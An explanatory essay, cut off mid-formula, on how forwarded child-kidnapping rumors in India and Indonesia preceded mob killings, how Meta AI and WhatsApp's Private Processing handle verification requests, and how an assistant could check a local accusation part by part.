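# Should AI assistants in messaging apps intervene when users ask about inflammatory rumors?

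## How forwarded rumors have led to mob killings

WhatsApp and similar apps carry private conversations between two people or within a group. Some now include an AI assistant, so a user who gets an alarming message can ask whether it is true. Most such questions are harmless, but a few concern the kinds of messages that have preceded killings, especially warnings that strangers are stealing children. The assistant's designers have to decide how it should respond to those, and whether a plain answer is enough. The cases in which people died are the best guide to what a better answer could have changed, and they vary more than the usual summary of a fake message and an angry mob suggests.

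A *rumor* is a claim that people pass to one another without confirmation, and it may turn out true, false or partly true. A *local accusation* is a rumor that a person or group in a named place has committed a crime or is about to commit one. For example, "Gangs steal children for their organs" is only a rumor, while "the men who just got off the bus in our village are here for the children" is also a local accusation. A *verification request* is a user's question to an assistant or fact-checker about whether a message is true. An assistant *intervenes* when it does more than answer the literal question, by adding a warning, declining part of the request, slowing the forwarding of a message, or speaking without being asked.

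### Rainpada, 1 July 2018

On a Sunday morning in July 2018, a crowd beat five men to death in Rainpada, a hamlet of about a thousand people in the Dhule district of Maharashtra, in western India. Two long articles, BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp — And Destroyed A Village* and one from the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism, give enough information to reconstruct the killings fairly closely, though they disagree on some details.

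In May 2018, weeks before the killings in Rainpada, a 22-year-old named Sunil Jagtap, who lived 45 miles away, received a WhatsApp video from a friend in a nearby city. It showed a photograph of dozens of dead children while a man's voice warned in Hindi that outsiders were stealing children for their organs. Jagtap did not forward it, but he saw others do so. The children in the photograph had died in the chemical attack on Ghouta, Syria, in August 2013. The rumor was easiest to check at this stage, because anyone who traced the nearly five-year-old picture would have known that the video was a fraud.

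Young people who had left the villages to work or study then passed such clips into the WhatsApp groups of their home villages. Sandeep Wadhwe, a student from the village of Mullge, described one of these groups to BuzzFeed News. Its members included the head of the village council, a police liaison and people from a few prominent families, and once they had heard a story, it spread by word of mouth. Members of a group like that had a second chance to check a story. Even without knowing where a photograph came from, they could have asked the liaison whether any child in the area had gone missing.

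By late June the fear no longer depended on phones. In Mullangi, six miles from Rainpada, parents stopped working their fields to avoid leaving their children alone, and some stopped sending them to school. Sakharam Pawar, a member of Rainpada's council, had been hearing about kidnappers for months from neighbors and their children. He could not read, owned an old Nokia and had never used WhatsApp, so he had no message to submit to anyone for checking.

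At about nine on the morning of 1 July, the five men got off a bus on their way to the weekly market. They belonged to a nomadic community that lives mostly on alms. They sat down under a tree to eat, and one of them gave a biscuit to a girl. According to the district's police superintendent and lawyers for some of the accused, a 22-year-old student then raised the alarm, stopped the men and began to question them, and others joined in. The claim that needed checking had changed from "gangs are stealing children" to "these men are the gang". No archive of debunked videos could have settled the new claim, but someone who knew the market or the community might have. The people standing there could have worked out among themselves whether any child was missing.

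Pawar heard the noise at about 9:30 and took it for a drunken brawl. When he got there, about 40 people were beating the men and a few hundred more were cheering. The beating lasted about an hour, although a small group pleaded with the crowd to wait for the police. Dozens of bystanders filmed it and posted the footage to WhatsApp groups. Someone a few miles away who had just received a clip of "kidnappers" being attacked by a crowd might also have asked an assistant to verify it. A reply about a Syrian photograph would have been accurate but nearly useless to that person, because the attack was still going on.

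Pawar and a few others managed to drag the men into the council office, lock the door and bar the windows. According to the Pulitzer Center's account, the crowd outside grew into the thousands over the next 40 minutes and then broke in. Police set out from the town of Pimpalner just after eleven and took almost an hour to arrive. Counting from half past nine, an hour of beating and 40 minutes of siege would put the break-in at about 11:10, around when the police were leaving. These times are approximate, but I doubt any message sent during the siege would have saved the men unless it reached someone nearby whom the crowd would obey.

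For weeks, anyone in the world could have checked the forged part of the rumor. The deadly part was a local accusation against five particular men, which existed for perhaps half an hour before the violence began and could be tested only by people on the spot. Outdated apps were another obstacle. BuzzFeed News looked at the phones of a dozen young people in the area and found the latest version of WhatsApp on only one, because people there copied apps from phone to phone. The other eleven phones would not have had an assistant that came with an update.

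### The film from Karachi

The Syrian photograph is *out-of-context media*, a real photograph or video attached to a false account of where, when or what it shows. A video that circulated in India that summer took a little more work to make misleading. According to the BBC's *Social media rumours in India*, it came from a safety film by a child welfare group in Pakistan, in which a man on a motorbike snatches a child from the street. At the end, he brings the child back to his friends and holds up a sign about how quickly a kidnapping can happen in Karachi.

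In June 2018, people forwarded a video clip after somebody had cut off its ending. The accompanying messages placed the scene in Bangalore and warned people there about "child-lifters", the common Indian term for kidnappers. The BBC estimates that mobs killed ten people after the clip spread.

The edited clip was genuine footage, so a person checking the images for signs of digital fakery would have found none. Only the full film shows that the clip is misleading, and even that doesn't prove there is no kidnapper in Bangalore, which is what a frightened parent wants to know. The Pulitzer Center's article also describes versions of the rumor that came with convincing forgeries of local police bulletins.

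In the same weeks, on 8 June 2018, a crowd of hundreds killed Nilotpal Das and Abijeet Nath in Karbi Anglong, a district of Assam in the north-east. The two men, from the city of Guwahati, had stopped at a village to ask for directions. According to the police, residents mistook them for the kidnappers they had been warned about on WhatsApp. As at Rainpada, people applied a general warning to strangers who were doing something ordinary.

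### The counts for 2017 and 2018

The Indian government kept no official tally, so the figures come from journalists. The BBC counted at least 31 deaths in 23 incidents over two years. It searched more than 30 million English-language news articles from February 2014 to July 2018 by keyword, narrowed them to 6,000 key incidents, and counted a death only if further reputable reports confirmed it. It required one report from a news website and one from a wire agency, or three from news websites if there was no wire report. IndiaSpend, a data journalism outlet whose figures the Pulitzer Center cites, counted 33 deaths in 69 incidents of mob violence between January 2017 and July 2018.

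The BBC counted 23 incidents and IndiaSpend 69, mostly because the BBC left out attacks that the victims survived. IndiaSpend must have included some of these, since it counted only 33 deaths, so nobody died in at least 36 of its incidents. The death counts differ only slightly, and the BBC's strict confirmation rule, its restriction to English, or the different but overlapping periods could easily explain the gap. In a mid-2018 essay, Niraja Gopal Jayal, a professor at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, gave slightly higher numbers: about 70 attacks since the start of 2017, with 36 people dead and about 100 injured.

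I would treat all of these counts as minimums. The BBC's search misses any attack that only a Marathi or Assamese newspaper covered. The wider counts, which include attacks that victims survived, are also more useful to someone designing an assistant, because similar rumors precede fatal and nonfatal beatings, and whether the victim lives may depend on how far away the police are.

The totals do not show what prompted each attack. Jayal cites an analysis that tried to sort 74 attacks over suspected child kidnapping by source. It attributed 34 to social media, 24 to WhatsApp, ten to suspicion and six to rumors that did not spread on social media. WhatsApp was named in about a third of the cases, and no online source was named in 16.

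### After 2018, and outside WhatsApp

In early 2023, kidnapping rumors spread across Indonesia from Sumatra to Papua, mostly through public TikTok videos rather than private chats. On 24 January in Sorong, a mob seized a woman accused of kidnapping while police were taking her to a station, and burned her to death. A month later, a similar accusation led to a riot in Wamena in which twelve people died. Two were traders whom the crowd took for kidnappers. The other ten were rioters, and police killed most of them.

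In North Musi Rawas, in southern Sumatra, Indonesia, a woman accused five travelling traders of kidnapping a child, and the head of her village sent residents several warnings over WhatsApp. A crowd then beat and injured the five. Residents who followed the usual advice to check with a local authority would have heard the accusation confirmed. The government had also recorded several real kidnappings since December 2022, so a reply assuring users that no children were being kidnapped in Indonesia would have been false.

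India's more recent cases often involve no message, as far as the reporting shows. On 16 June 2026, a mob in the Rayagada district of Odisha, in eastern India, attacked two young charity workers as kidnapping rumors spread through the area. According to Stephen, in *Mob strips, molests Delhi NGO intern after kidnapping scare*, the two were navigating with Google Maps when a man stopped them, tried to take their scooter keys and demanded identification. The woman showed him her identity card, but he refused to believe it. Villagers chased the pair on motorcycles, caught them when the scooter skidded, beat them both and sexually assaulted the woman. The crowd later pursued the police car to the health centre. Police arrested 20 people. Stephen does not name any app that spread the rumor.

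In Lucknow in November 2026, a woman with a mental disability picked up a child in a slum, and people there tied her up and beat her. She survived. A viral video of the assault led the police to the attackers, according to Rediff's *Police Detain Three After Woman Assaulted Over Child-Lifting Rumour* (2026). Nothing in the police account suggests that a forwarded warning preceded the attack.

### Baruipur: a real crime and the wrong man

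In each of the Indian cases above, the accusation was false and, as far as anyone knows, the crime had never happened. The case in Baruipur, near Kolkata in West Bengal, is different and harder for an assistant to deal with.

On the afternoon of 4 July 2026, an eleven-year-old girl (some reports say twelve) left her home in the village of Surjyapur to buy a birthday present for a friend and did not come back. Her family went to the police that evening, at 8:30 according to a relative who spoke to The Wire, or at about ten according to The Quint. The relatives say the police did nothing that night.

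*10 CCTV Clips, 1 Pair of Shoes, and a Swamp*, by the journalist Antara Swarnakar, describes how young men from the village went from shop to shop asking for security recordings and collected nearly ten clips. Two clips, from 4:27 and 4:42 pm, seemed to show the girl with a local rickshaw puller. His wife said he was out, but people at the door noticed a pair of shoes inside and refused to leave until he appeared. Before dawn he led them to a pond, where they found the girl's body in a sack. Up to this point the crowd had done better than the authorities, and police later treated the same man as a principal suspect.

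The rickshaw puller had also named others, one of them only by a nickname and his father's name. The Quint has the fullest account of what followed. The crowd went looking for these men, decided that a driver named Indrajit Tanti was the one with the nickname, and handed him and two others to the local police outpost. The police soon released all three. Residents attributed this to pressure from a local politician of the governing party. The party denies it, and one of its leaders told The Wire that one of the men had escaped through a window. Tanti's father said that his son came home, told him the police had released him because he had done nothing, and went to sleep. At around eight in the morning, by the father's account, a mob dragged Tanti out of the house and killed him.

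Tanti's family says the nickname belonged to a relative of his. The state's chief minister declared Tanti innocent, and IANS's *Suvendu Adhikari gives Rs 25 Lakh aid to family of lynched youth* (2026) reports that by 11 July the police investigation had cleared him of any part in the crime. One lawyer still disputes this, telling The Quint that residents insist the nickname was Tanti's and that the chief minister spoke before the investigation was complete. The rickshaw puller cannot clear up the matter because police shot him dead in custody within days. They say he grabbed an officer's gun.

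The mistaken identification that led to Tanti's killing seems to have begun with a suspect's spoken words and a crowd's guess about whom he meant. The reporting does not support the claim that a forwarded message caused the killing. Mogul and Shah report in *Child's rape and murder in India sparks mob and police killings* (2026) that video of the recovery of the child's body spread widely on social media and stirred anger far from the village. News Arena India attributes the attack to "suspicion and misinformation" but does not say how the misinformation spread.

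A message forwarded that morning could have said that a girl from Surjyapur had been murdered and that Indrajit Tanti was involved. An assistant checking it would have found a missing child, a body and a police case. These confirmed the murder, but a user could easily have taken them as support for the claim about Tanti too. A search would have made things worse. On 6 July, The Week's *Baruipur child murder* (2026) called the dead man a suspect. The Wire's report from the village, describing the situation that same day, presented him in a heading as the man who had helped transport the girl, although the text below said "allegedly" and quoted his mother's denial. Reports differ even on his surname and age, which some give as Tanti and 26 and The Quint gives as Mondal and 36. Good newspapers were working quickly from villagers' accounts, which for some days repeated the rumor.

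The only evidence in Tanti's favor that morning was that the police had released him. The crowd took this as proof that the police were protecting the guilty.

### Was it the app?

After the Rainpada killings, India's IT ministry told WhatsApp that it could not evade responsibility. Gopalakrishnan S., a senior ministry official, compared the company to a gun manufacturer that denies responsibility for killings committed with its guns. WhatsApp replied that it was horrified, and over the following weeks it began labelling forwarded messages and limiting forwarding.

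Timing is part of the evidence against the app. Of the BBC's 23 fatal incidents, 20 fell between April and July 2018, when the kidnapping videos were circulating. The killings were spread over 12 states, which makes separate local quarrels an unlikely cause. Rainpada's police superintendent said that 26 of the 28 people arrested were aged 20 to 25 and used WhatsApp. Pawar, the council member, could think of no explanation other than the app in a village without a history of violence.

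The testimony seems to me the weaker evidence. WhatsApp was the most used app in India, so finding it on young men's phones proves very little. Lawyers for the accused also stressed the videos, but their clients stood to gain if a court believed they had honestly mistaken the victims for kidnappers. Nobody has supplied a comparison with the many places where people watched the same clips and attacked no one. Lynching is also older than the app. BuzzFeed News mentions reports of more than 2,000 cases in India between 2000 and 2012. Mobs can therefore form without WhatsApp, but the timing suggests that it still added a good deal in 2018.

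*WhatsApp Vigilantes*, a London School of Economics report by Banaji, Bhat and colleagues, makes the most detailed argument on the other side. Between November 2018 and August 2019, the researchers ran focus groups with users in four Indian states, interviewed experts and analysed forwarded messages. They conclude that commentators have overestimated the role of the technology and underestimated that of broadcast news, ministers' speeches and local conditions. They found that in most cases people spread the misinformation behind lynchings and other discriminatory violence out of prejudice and ideology, and that digital illiteracy had little to do with it. WhatsApp paid for the research through an award scheme, and findings that play down the role of technology suit the company. But the report also says that WhatsApp can do much more to prevent deaths, and it calls for changes the company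 is unlikely to have welcomed, such as restricting users to sharing with one group at a time.

The study by Banaji and colleagues makes a distinction that people often miss when they cite it for the claim that prejudice drives these killings. Its finding about ideology concerns violence against Muslims, Dalits (the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy) and other minorities, frequently over the alleged slaughter of cows. For rumors about kidnapping and organ theft, the researchers found other motives: a general mistrust of strangers and strong trust in the person or group that had sent the message. Some users thought it a civic duty to pass on even unverified warnings, some liked to be the first with local news, and some doubted a message but kept quiet out of respect for the sender.

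Jayal's argument has a similar gap. She holds that WhatsApp facilitates mob violence without causing it, and that the real problem is that vigilantes expect to go unpunished. Her evidence comes from killings over cows. A government minister had publicly congratulated men convicted of one such killing. But she also says that attacks on supposed kidnappers result almost entirely from rumors, that the victims come from no particular social group, and that the authorities do act against the attackers, if slowly. Impunity explains the cow killings better than it explains the killings in Rainpada, where police soon arrested 28 people.

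The cases offer stronger evidence that distrust of the police contributes to mob killings. At Baruipur, it was present at every stage, from the family's ignored report to how the crowd interpreted Tanti's release. A lawyer for the protesters told The Quint that there would have been no lynching if the police had kept the suspects in custody. Some killings happen without a kidnapping rumor. On 9 June 2026, elsewhere in the same part of West Bengal, a man lost his way in a market and could not answer when people asked him in Bengali who he was. The Wire reports that they took him for a thief, tied him up and beat him to death. Some of the accused later spoke of a rumor about his behavior towards a pregnant woman, which police had yet to verify.

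How much an assistant could prevent depends on which of these accounts is right. If the videos caused the fear, a correction in May, sent to people like Jagtap and passed on by them, might have left Rainpada less frightened in July. If people share a story because it fits what they already think of Muslims or Dalits, they have little reason to ask whether it is true, and an assistant that searches the news may repeat the same prejudice to those who do. Banaji and colleagues warn that users who look for a second source often find the falsehood repeated there. If people believe a story because they trust the sender, the assistant has to contradict someone like an uncle, and it helps most by giving a doubtful user something short and polite to post in the group. Where people distrust the police, a reply that relies on a police statement will fail to convince the people who most need to hear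 it. An assistant would have had no chance to help the man in the market, because there was nothing to check and nobody asked.

I think the messages made people afraid, but who died depended on other things, such as a biscuit, a wrong turn, a nickname or an hour's drive from the nearest police. An assistant can help ease the fear if people ask it early. Once a crowd has picked out a person, the assistant can do much less, and a careless reply that repeats a name or treats a real crime as proof of who committed it could make matters worse.

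## What an assistant inside an encrypted app can see and do

WhatsApp protects its chats with *end-to-end encryption*, which lets only the people in a chat read its messages. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipients' phones can unscramble it. WhatsApp's servers need to identify the recipients' accounts to deliver the scrambled message, but they never handle its words or pictures in readable form.

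In 2018, therefore, WhatsApp could not have searched its users' chats for the clip from Karachi. An assistant that runs on a server can't read encrypted chats either, so someone in the chat has to send it the message. Suppose a member of a village group asks about a kidnapping warning using Meta AI, the assistant that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has built into the app. The member's phone, which can decrypt the warning, sends Meta AI a copy. The original stays encrypted in the group, but what happens to the copy depends on how the member asked.

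### Four ways to ask Meta AI

In a group, a user can type "@Meta AI" and a question. Factly, an Indian fact-checking outlet, reports that, according to WhatsApp's Help Center, Meta can access only the messages that mention @Meta AI or that users deliberately share with it. It can't access the rest of the chat, so a person who tags the assistant and asks "is this true?" has to share the warning too. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* points out that everyone in the chat sees both the question and the answer.

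A public answer could do a lot of good in a group like the one in Mullge, where it would immediately reach the head of the village council and the police liaison, but a wrong answer would reach them just as fast. Tagging the assistant also shows the group who asked. Some users in the study by Banaji and colleagues kept their doubts to themselves, and tagging an assistant under an elder's warning would reveal those doubts to everyone in the group.

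In September 2026, users on Reddit and Facebook reported that tagging Meta AI had stopped working in some groups. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) found no confirmation from Meta, and WhatsApp's Help Center still listed the feature. The likelier explanations are an outdated app, a staggered regional release, or Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting that blocks AI features in a particular chat. *WhatsApp'ın yapay zekâsı mesajlarınızı okuyor mu?* (Demirel, 2026), a guide for Turkish users dated 23 October, still covered tagging in groups. A general withdrawal looks unlikely, though people in some groups may tag the assistant and get no reply.

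In August 2025, WhatsApp began giving some Android testers an "Ask Meta AI" shortcut in the menu of individual messages. Neowin's *WhatsApp beta adds new Meta AI fact-check tool* describes how it works. The user picks a message, taps the shortcut, writes a question and presses send. WhatsApp shares nothing until then. Because users write their own questions, two people can forward the same warning and ask different things, such as "is this true?" and "who are these men?" Users without the shortcut can still forward a message to Meta AI manually.

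On 13 May 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a temporary conversation with Meta AI. It runs on *Private Processing*, WhatsApp's system for running AI on messages in a sealed server environment that Meta says it cannot read. The assistant sees only what the user puts into that conversation. Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that nothing is saved, and according to Quartz (2026), leaving the app or locking the phone ends the session. Jungco (2026) reported in *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* that it accepted only text at launch. This is a serious limit for this kind of rumor, because someone who had received the photograph from Ghouta could have described dozens of dead children but could not have given the assistant the picture to trace.

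Side Chat, which WhatsApp began testing in June 2026, also uses Private Processing, but it draws on the conversation the user is in. The user swipes left to open a panel that nobody else in the chat can see, and asks a question there. WABetaInfo lists summarizing recent messages, explaining something and drafting a reply among its uses. Side Chat comes closest of the four routes to what a village group member who doubts a rumor needs. It could take into account a reply from ten messages earlier saying that no child was missing, then help the user word a polite answer to whoever sent the rumor. WhatsApp never opens the panel by itself, so Side Chat helps only people who ask.

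Advanced Chat Privacy blocks both tagging and Side Chat. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, a group's administrator can stop other members from changing the setting. An administrator can therefore keep the AI out of the group, whether to protect privacy or to discourage members from checking his warnings. A member could still retype the message into an Incognito Chat.

When a user tags the assistant or chooses "Ask Meta AI", Meta receives the text and may keep it. *Explained*, from the Irish internet safety programme Webwise, repeats the app's advice not to share sensitive information, because the AI may retain it to improve its responses. Meta connected its ordinary assistant to Google and Bing in 2024, and WhatsApp advertises it for answering questions and editing photos.

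| Route | What Meta AI reads | Who sees the answer | Web search | Images | What Meta keeps | Availability in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| @Meta AI in a group | The tagged message and anything shared with it | Everyone in the chat | Yes | Meta AI handles photos, though perhaps not in every group | Prompts, shared messages and feedback | Probably still general, with unexplained failures in some groups |
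| "Ask Meta AI" on a message | The chosen message and the user's question | The user | Yes | Probably, as in the ordinary Meta AI chat | Prompts, shared messages and feedback | In Android testing from August 2025; forwarding by hand also works |
| Incognito Chat | Only what the user enters | The user | Apparently yes; the user can turn it off | Text only at launch | Nothing after the session | Launched in May 2026, with a rollout over the following months |
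| Side Chat | Messages in that chat | The user | On by default; the user can turn it off | WABetaInfo describes only text tasks | Nothing after the request | Very few users in June 2026, with no date for general release |

### Private Processing, step by step

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot look inside while it works. Private Processing consists of many such environments in Meta's data centres, plus arrangements to keep Meta from knowing whose request has gone to which machine. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper last revised on 20 October 2026, describes how the system handles a request, step by step. Suppose a user asks whether the men named in a warning have really kidnapped a child.

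1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that a genuine WhatsApp app is making the request without identifying the user.
2. The phone opens a connection through a relay run by an outside company, Fastly. The relay can see the phone's internet address but not the contents, and it strips the address off before passing the request to Meta.
3. Meta's gateway checks the credential and picks a sealed machine without knowing who is asking.
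4. The machine returns an *attestation*, a report signed by its processor that identifies the software running on it. The phone checks the report against a log kept by Cloudflare, another outside company, and refuses to connect if the two don't match.
5. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that only the phone and the machine hold. Inside, a program called the orchestrator passes the question to one or more AI models and puts their results together.
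6. The machine encrypts the answer, sends it back and keeps nothing. If the user has a follow-up question, the phone must send the earlier conversation again.

For some features, the traffic goes straight to the chosen machine after the fourth step. Meta may then see the phone's internet address, but still not the message.

Web search is a larger privacy gap. When a question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to an outside search engine. Meta does not link the query to the user, limits it to 100 characters and allows five queries per prompt, each visible to the user. An accusation can still fit within that limit. The query "Indrajit Tanti Baruipur girl murder" has 35 characters, and Meta's servers would receive the name of the accused man without learning who had asked about him. A user can avoid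 this by turning search off, but then the model can use only the information it already has, which is very little help with a crime committed yesterday.

These queries are also almost the only readable text that leaves the sealed machines. The company could in principle detect a spreading rumor from a sudden run of searches about kidnappers in one district, though Meta's paper describes no such monitoring.

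### How well the seal holds

Meta hired two security firms to look for flaws before launch. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers the message-summarizing service, which the firm began examining in January 2025. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* says the review took 115 person-days and reached a favourable verdict on privacy, but warned about critical dependencies and remaining points of attack. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities across the two reports, which sounds worse than it was, since Trail of Bits rated 12 of its 28 issues as informational.

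One of the serious flaws was that the attestation in the fourth step had no guarantee of freshness, so an attacker could have presented an old report as a current one. In the design Meta now describes, the phone sends a random number that the machine must include in its report, so an old report fails the check. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model, but warns against treating sealed hardware as a cure-all.

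Both audits are older than Incognito Chat and Side Chat. Meta acknowledges in its paper that AMD, which makes the processors, does not promise protection against certain attacks that infer secrets from a chip's patterns of memory use. It also acknowledges that Cloudflare's log is a simple list, without the mathematical structure that makes some public logs hard to alter unnoticed. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* adds that no court had yet tested the system against a subpoena.

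These dangers seem small for someone checking a kidnapping rumor. A neighbor who wants to know who doubted him will look over the person's shoulder rather than attack a data centre.

### Safeguards that have to be there beforehand

If the ordinary Meta AI started telling people that a named man was a kidnapper, Meta could find some of those conversations and correct the fault. It could not do this if the conversations took place inside Private Processing. Social Media Today notes that Meta cannot read Incognito chats even to assess whether the answers were accurate.

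Meta's paper says the software lets the company log approved kinds of information, including request numbers, types of operation, errors with the sensitive parts removed, numerical counters, and processor and memory use. Staff might learn that requests had failed at 9:40 on a Sunday morning, but not that the requests concerned five men under a tree in Rainpada. Some of the models inside the system may classify what users send, and one might flag a message as a call to violence. Meta says it designed the system so that nobody at the company can work out the results, even from the amount of data passing between machines.

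Any protection therefore has to be in place before the user asks. Designers can put it in the model's training, in the *system prompt* (the standing instructions a company gives a model), in a second model that checks the first, or on the phone. Meta already loads some such material. Its paper lists a set of thresholds for "integrity checks", an integrity database and a list of trending topics, but doesn't explain what they contain. A similar list could include the fact that the photograph of dead children circulating in Maharashtra came from Syria, and no one would have to read any chats to add it. That would have helped with the general rumor at Rainpada, but not with the accusation against the five men.

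A phone could compare a picture with a stored list of known fakes before sending anything to a server, but only if its owner had updated the app. BuzzFeed News found that few people around Rainpada had done so.

Outsiders can check little of this by inspection. Meta lets eligible researchers examine the system's programs but keeps the models and system prompts private. The log can reveal that a prompt has changed, but not its new wording. Researchers can test how the assistant handles accusations by asking it about invented ones, as ordinary users would. Meta's own staff also rely heavily on this method. Users can also send in a screenshot or an exported record of the exchange, an option WhatsApp leaves off by default. These reports may miss bad answers that users believed, because those users have no reason to complain.

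The assistant also lacks some knowledge that a human fact-checker would have. Fact-checkers who run a *tipline*, a messaging account to which users send suspicious messages, may notice fifty people asking about the same village in one evening. Private Processing handles each request separately, so the assistant can't use the first forty-nine requests when it answers the fiftieth. It also may not know where the user is. The record that users can export includes the phone's language, time-zone offset and country code, and the paper lists no more precise location. Those details would be enough to choose India's emergency number, but not to recognise that the accused man lives two streets away.

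Correcting an answer later is even harder. Suppose fifty people had asked about Indrajit Tanti in Incognito Chat on the morning of the Baruipur killing, and the assistant had told them he was a suspect. When the police cleared him days later, Meta could not have sent those people a new answer, because it would have had no record of who they were or what they had asked. An answer given in Incognito Chat should therefore include the date and say what is still uncertain.

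The private routes can still be a reasonable choice, because a villager may be willing to question a powerful man's message only in a conversation that no one else can read. But that privacy means the designers have to rely mostly on tests to find the assistant's errors before a frightened user does.

### Assistants from other companies

Until January 2026, people could also talk to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot on WhatsApp. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*. Meta then shut out rival general-purpose assistants. Law Society Gazette's *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* (2026) reports that Meta readmitted them in March for a fee that the European Commission, the EU's competition regulator, regarded as a ban in practice.

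On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigated. The order runs until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had confirmed a return that month. The case concerns the European market, so it does not guarantee access for users in Maharashtra or Sumatra.

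WhatsApp may eventually let users add other assistants. The News International's *WhatsApp beta to let you add up to 5 AI agents* (2026) describes a feature, in limited Android testing that September, that would let users set up an outside AI agent and talk to it like any other contact.

The company that runs a rival chatbot can read what users send it, even over an encrypted connection, because the chatbot is the other party to the conversation. That company can keep the exchange, study the mistakes in it and change the chatbot, all of which Meta has given up in Incognito Chat. The rival company can also give the record to a court.

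Other messaging apps differ in how much they encrypt. Telegram's ordinary chats and groups, where users can call on AI bots, are not end-to-end encrypted; only its "secret chats" between two people are. X Chat, which X introduced in 2025 and which sits beside the company's assistant Grok, offers end-to-end encryption, but X designed it to store users' private keys on its own servers behind a PIN, which cryptographers have criticised. LINE, the main messaging app in Japan, encrypts text end to end by default in one-to-one chats and smaller groups. Google Messages does so for chats between its users in the newer RCS format, but not for ordinary SMS, and Google has told users that their chats with its assistant Gemini in the app are not end-to-end encrypted. In all four apps, a warning that someone forwards to an assistant on a company's server loses whatever protection it had in the chat, unless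 the company has built something like Private Processing.

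## Checking an accusation part by part

Suppose a member of a village group chat forwards a photograph of two men beside a white van to an assistant, along with this fictional warning, and asks whether it is true: "Two men in a white van took a child near the Station Road bus stand this morning. This is them. Stop them before they reach the highway, and send this to every group."

The sender has made several claims at once, and some may be right while others are wrong, so it isn't safe to call the whole message "true" or "false". It helps to split the message into five parts: the event, the place and time, the media, the identity of the accused, and the action the sender wants.

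The alleged event is that somebody took a child. The child's family and the nearest police station would know whether this happened, and a news search is a poor substitute for asking them. The checker also has to be careful with the word "took", because people retelling the story can turn a child who is lost, late home or with one parent in a custody dispute into a kidnapping victim.

The place and time may be less precise than they look. Many Indian towns have a Station Road, and the words "this morning" stay in a message however long people keep forwarding it. An assistant can ask which town the user thinks the message is about and when it arrived. It can also search for older messages with the same wording but a different town, which would be strong evidence that someone has recycled the warning.

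A reverse image search looks for earlier copies of the photograph. If the picture appeared in a car advertisement two years ago, it cannot show this morning's kidnappers. If no earlier copy turns up, the picture may well be new, but it shows only two men and a van, and the men could be electricians waiting for a customer.

The claim that these two men are the kidnappers rests entirely on the words "This is them". Only a witness or an investigation could support that claim, and an assistant has neither. The chance that they took a child cannot be higher than the chance that anyone did, and it is usually much lower.

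The requested action is neither true nor false, but an assistant can ask what would happen if the user followed it and some other part of the message was wrong. Here is one way the case could turn out:

| Part | After an hour | The next day |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Unconfirmed | False: a girl went missing, and her family found her at an aunt's house |
| Place and time | The bus stand exists; nothing else is known | Partly true: she did set off from there that morning |
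| Media | False: the photograph comes from an old advertisement | False |
| Identity of the accused | No evidence, since the photograph was all there was | False |
| Requested action | Dangerous, and unnecessary if the user can call the police | Dangerous |

After an hour, the assistant can already give a firm answer about the photograph even if it has no information about the child. The usual mistake is to apply one verdict to all five parts of the accusation. Proof that the photograph is old does not show that every child is safe, just as the real murder at Baruipur did not show that Indrajit Tanti was involved.

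Many false accusations have a true part. During the American riots of the 1960s, someone in Seattle reported a gang of young black men armed with clubs on a street corner. According to Time, they were a junior baseball team out of uniform, waiting for a bus with their bats. *Rumor Control During Civil Disorders* (Webb, 1969), a guide for American city managers, describes a worse case from Tampa, Florida. A deputy sheriff died in the early stages of unrest, and the news agencies reported that rioters had killed him. Reporters established within 30 minutes that he had died of a heart attack, but by then the city was in turmoil. In the Watts district of Los Angeles in 1965, people heard that police had beaten the pregnant girlfriend of a man they had arrested. CityLab (2015) traces this story to a real arrest, probably of a woman in the crowd who was wearing a loose smock and had no connection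 with the man.

### What an empty search is worth

A local accusation is hard to check online because there may be nothing to find yet. A reporter has to hear about a kidnapping, call the police and write the story, and a small town may have no reporter. People talk most before any report appears. *Rumors Have Rules*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a "basic law of rumor" that Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed in 1946, which holds that a rumor's strength is proportional to its importance to the listener multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence. This is only a rule of thumb, but it suggests why partial verdicts are worth giving. Although an assistant can't make a kidnapping matter less to a parent, it can remove some of the ambiguity by showing that the photograph is two years old.

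Language can widen the gap. For *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues, 2021), three native speakers of each of several Indian languages judged which of about 1,000 WhatsApp messages and fact-check headlines contained a claim. Their agreement was about 0.6 in Hindi, Malayalam and Tamil but only 0.30 in Bengali, the main language of Baruipur, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The low Bengali score may reflect those three readers more than the language. Still, developers train and test their software on judgements like these, so it may be less reliable at identifying the claims in a Bengali speaker's message, which it has to do before it can search.

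Many warnings are not text. In *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, Shahi and Hale (2025) report that only about 38% of the messages users sent to six Indian fact-checking organisations during the elections were text claims. The rest included images, video and voice notes. A voice note has no headline to search for and often no date. It has to be transcribed first, and if the speaker uses a local dialect, the software may get the name of the village wrong.

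An empty search is still evidence. How much it proves depends on how likely a real kidnapping would be to show up by then, and Bayes' rule turns that into a number:

P(real | nothing found) = P(nothing | real) × P(real) ÷ [P(nothing | real) × P(real) + P(nothing | not real) × P(not real)]

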